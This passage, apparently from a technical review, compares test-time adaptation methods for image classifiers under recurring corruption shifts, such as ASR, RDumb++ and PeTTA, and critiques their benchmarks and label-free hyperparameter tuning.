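With invented settings of r₀ = 0.1 and λᵣ = 0.5, a value of −5.0 against an average of −5.6 gives r = 0.4, so ASR would restore the last six layers of a 15-layer network.

ASR is also meant to recover useful learning after a reset. It keeps an average of its earlier adapted weights and pulls the model's current weights towards that average, most strongly for weights that mattered in earlier domains. The pull grows with the share of images on which the adapted model and the source model disagree.

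The table shows accuracies with ROID as the underlying method. The last column is the average over 20 cycles of the four-corruption stream.

| Method | CCC-Easy | CCC-Medium | CCC-Hard | Four corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROID | 49.9% | 40.5% | 12.5% | 38.0% |
| With resets every 1,000 updates | 49.7% | 40.1% | 15.4% | 37.2% |
| With ReservoirTTA | 50.9% | 40.9% | 13.7% | 36.8% |
| With ASR | 51.4% | 42.8% | 22.2% | 41.6% |

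The 44% improvement that Lim and colleagues report on CCC-Hard is relative. The absolute gain over periodic resets is 6.8 points, still by far the largest in the table. On the four-corruption stream, ASR improved from 35.7% in the first cycle to 43.0% in the last, while periodic resets stayed near 35.7%, so ASR clearly keeps something that full resets discard. But three of the four corruptions are kinds of noise, so the gain is weak evidence of memory for one domain. ReservoirTTA may do poorly here because its separate models can't share what they learn about similar kinds of noise.

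Resets on a fixed schedule help less when the shifts are irregular. On one ordering of CCC-Hard, periodic resets raised ROID's accuracy from 9.6% to 14.0% when each step had a fixed length. With random lengths, the resets lowered it from 16.5% to 16.0%. ASR reached more than 21% in both cases.

It is less certain whether the timing of its resets explains ASR's success. In the ablation, Lim and colleagues replaced the adaptive timing with a reset every 20,000 steps, and average accuracy on CCC fell from 38.3% to 35.9%. That interval is 20 times as long as RDumb's, so the comparison mixes the effect of timing with that of frequency. They also found that on one stream, lowering the threshold, which causes more unnecessary resets, improved the results. A better control would use the same number of resets as ASR, but at random times.

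*RDumb++* (Mishra, 2026) tests the other method, also called RDumb++, on nine CCC-Medium streams of one million images each, less than a seventh of the original length. One version tracks the running mean and standard deviation of the prediction entropy and resets the model when the current entropy is more than 2.5 standard deviations from the mean. A second version monitors the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the predicted probabilities differ from a reference. Either version can restore the source weights fully or move the model halfway back to them.

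| Method | Fast changes | Medium | Slow | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 15.8% | 17.2% | 17.5% | 16.8% |
| RDumb | 37.4% | 42.7% | 44.7% | 41.6% |
| Entropy, full reset | 43.1% | 44.3% | 45.2% | 44.2% |
| Entropy, soft reset | 40.2% | 40.6% | 44.3% | 41.7% |
| Divergence, full reset | 42.7% | 43.5% | 45.0% | 43.8% |
| Divergence, soft reset | 43.4% | 37.8% | 43.8% | 41.7% |

The best version is 2.6 points more accurate than RDumb on average, with a gain of 5.7 points on the fast streams but only 0.5 on the slow ones. Soft resets, which are meant to preserve useful learning, gain less than 0.1 points. Mishra reports gains of 3 to 5 points in one place and 2 to 3 in another, but only the lower range fits the table's average. Each table entry is an average over three seeds, reported without a spread.

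The trigger may also fire often without any real change. If the scores were independent and normally distributed, about 1.2% would be more than 2.5 standard deviations from the mean. With one check per batch, this would cause a false alarm about every 80 batches, much more often than RDumb resets. Real scores don't fit these assumptions exactly, so the results should include the number of resets, which Mishra doesn't report.

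Full resets limit damage in RDumb++ the same way they do in RDumb. When snow replaces fog, entropy can jump simply because the weather has changed, and a reset then erases the model's adaptation to fog. Mishra didn't test returning domains and lists the lack of long-term memory as a limitation.

### Choosing the settings without test labels

Every method in this section has settings that an operator must tune without labels from the live stream. If researchers pick them by accuracy on the test stream, the published result is better than an operator should expect.

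Press and colleagues avoided this for the reset interval by tuning it on labelled images with corruptions that don't appear in the test. Lim and colleagues tuned on 5% of one held-out CCC-Hard stream and kept the same settings for every dataset. That is also fair, though it may favour CCC-Hard, where ASR has its largest gain.

Mishra compared thresholds on CCC-Medium itself, and the headline result uses the best one. Accuracy was 43.5% at a threshold of 2.0, 44.2% at 2.5 and 42.8% at 3.0, where less than half of the lead over RDumb remains. Another problem is that the best setting in the soft-reset tests reached 44.3%, while both soft versions are listed at 41.7% in the main table.

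The strength of PeTTA's pull matters little. Values of λ₀ from 1 to 100 gave errors between 60.5% and 62.4% on ImageNet-C. How PeTTA measures the distance between weights matters far more. It uses cosine similarity, and switching to squared distance gave an error of 70.8%, well above ROID's 62.4%. Neither measure caused collapse, so Hoang and colleagues conclude that PeTTA works with either, but squared distance raised the error by about ten points.

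PeTTA also needs images from the source domain to compute its feature statistics. By default, the experiments used clean versions of the same photographs that later appeared with corruptions. The advantage is probably small, because the method uses no labels from these images and stores only means and variances. Still, a stricter test would compute the statistics from other photographs.

ReservoirTTA sets its threshold for new groups from the distances between source images, which requires no test labels. The maximum number of stored models is harder to choose. On CIFAR-100-C, the error stopped improving at about 16 models, close to the true number of corruptions. An operator who doesn't know how many conditions to expect is better off setting the limit too high than too low.

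Warning signs computed without labels are a poor substitute for a labelled validation set. Low prediction entropy can mean that the model is accurate or that it predicts the same class for every input. Press and colleagues found that a failing model's weights grow very large, but only after its accuracy has collapsed.

For the junction camera, engineers can create labelled tuning data from their own daytime photographs:

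1. Divide the labelled photographs into a tuning set and a test set.
2. Add some types of artificial corruption to the tuning set and reserve others for the test set.
3. Choose the settings on recurring streams made from the tuning set, and give every method, including the one with periodic resets, the same number of attempts.
4. Fix the settings and run the test streams once, with several orderings and seeds.
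5. Repeat the test with nearby settings to see how much the result depends on them, but don't replace the original choice.

For methods with resets, the tuning streams should vary the length of the visits, so that the chosen interval doesn't depend on one schedule.
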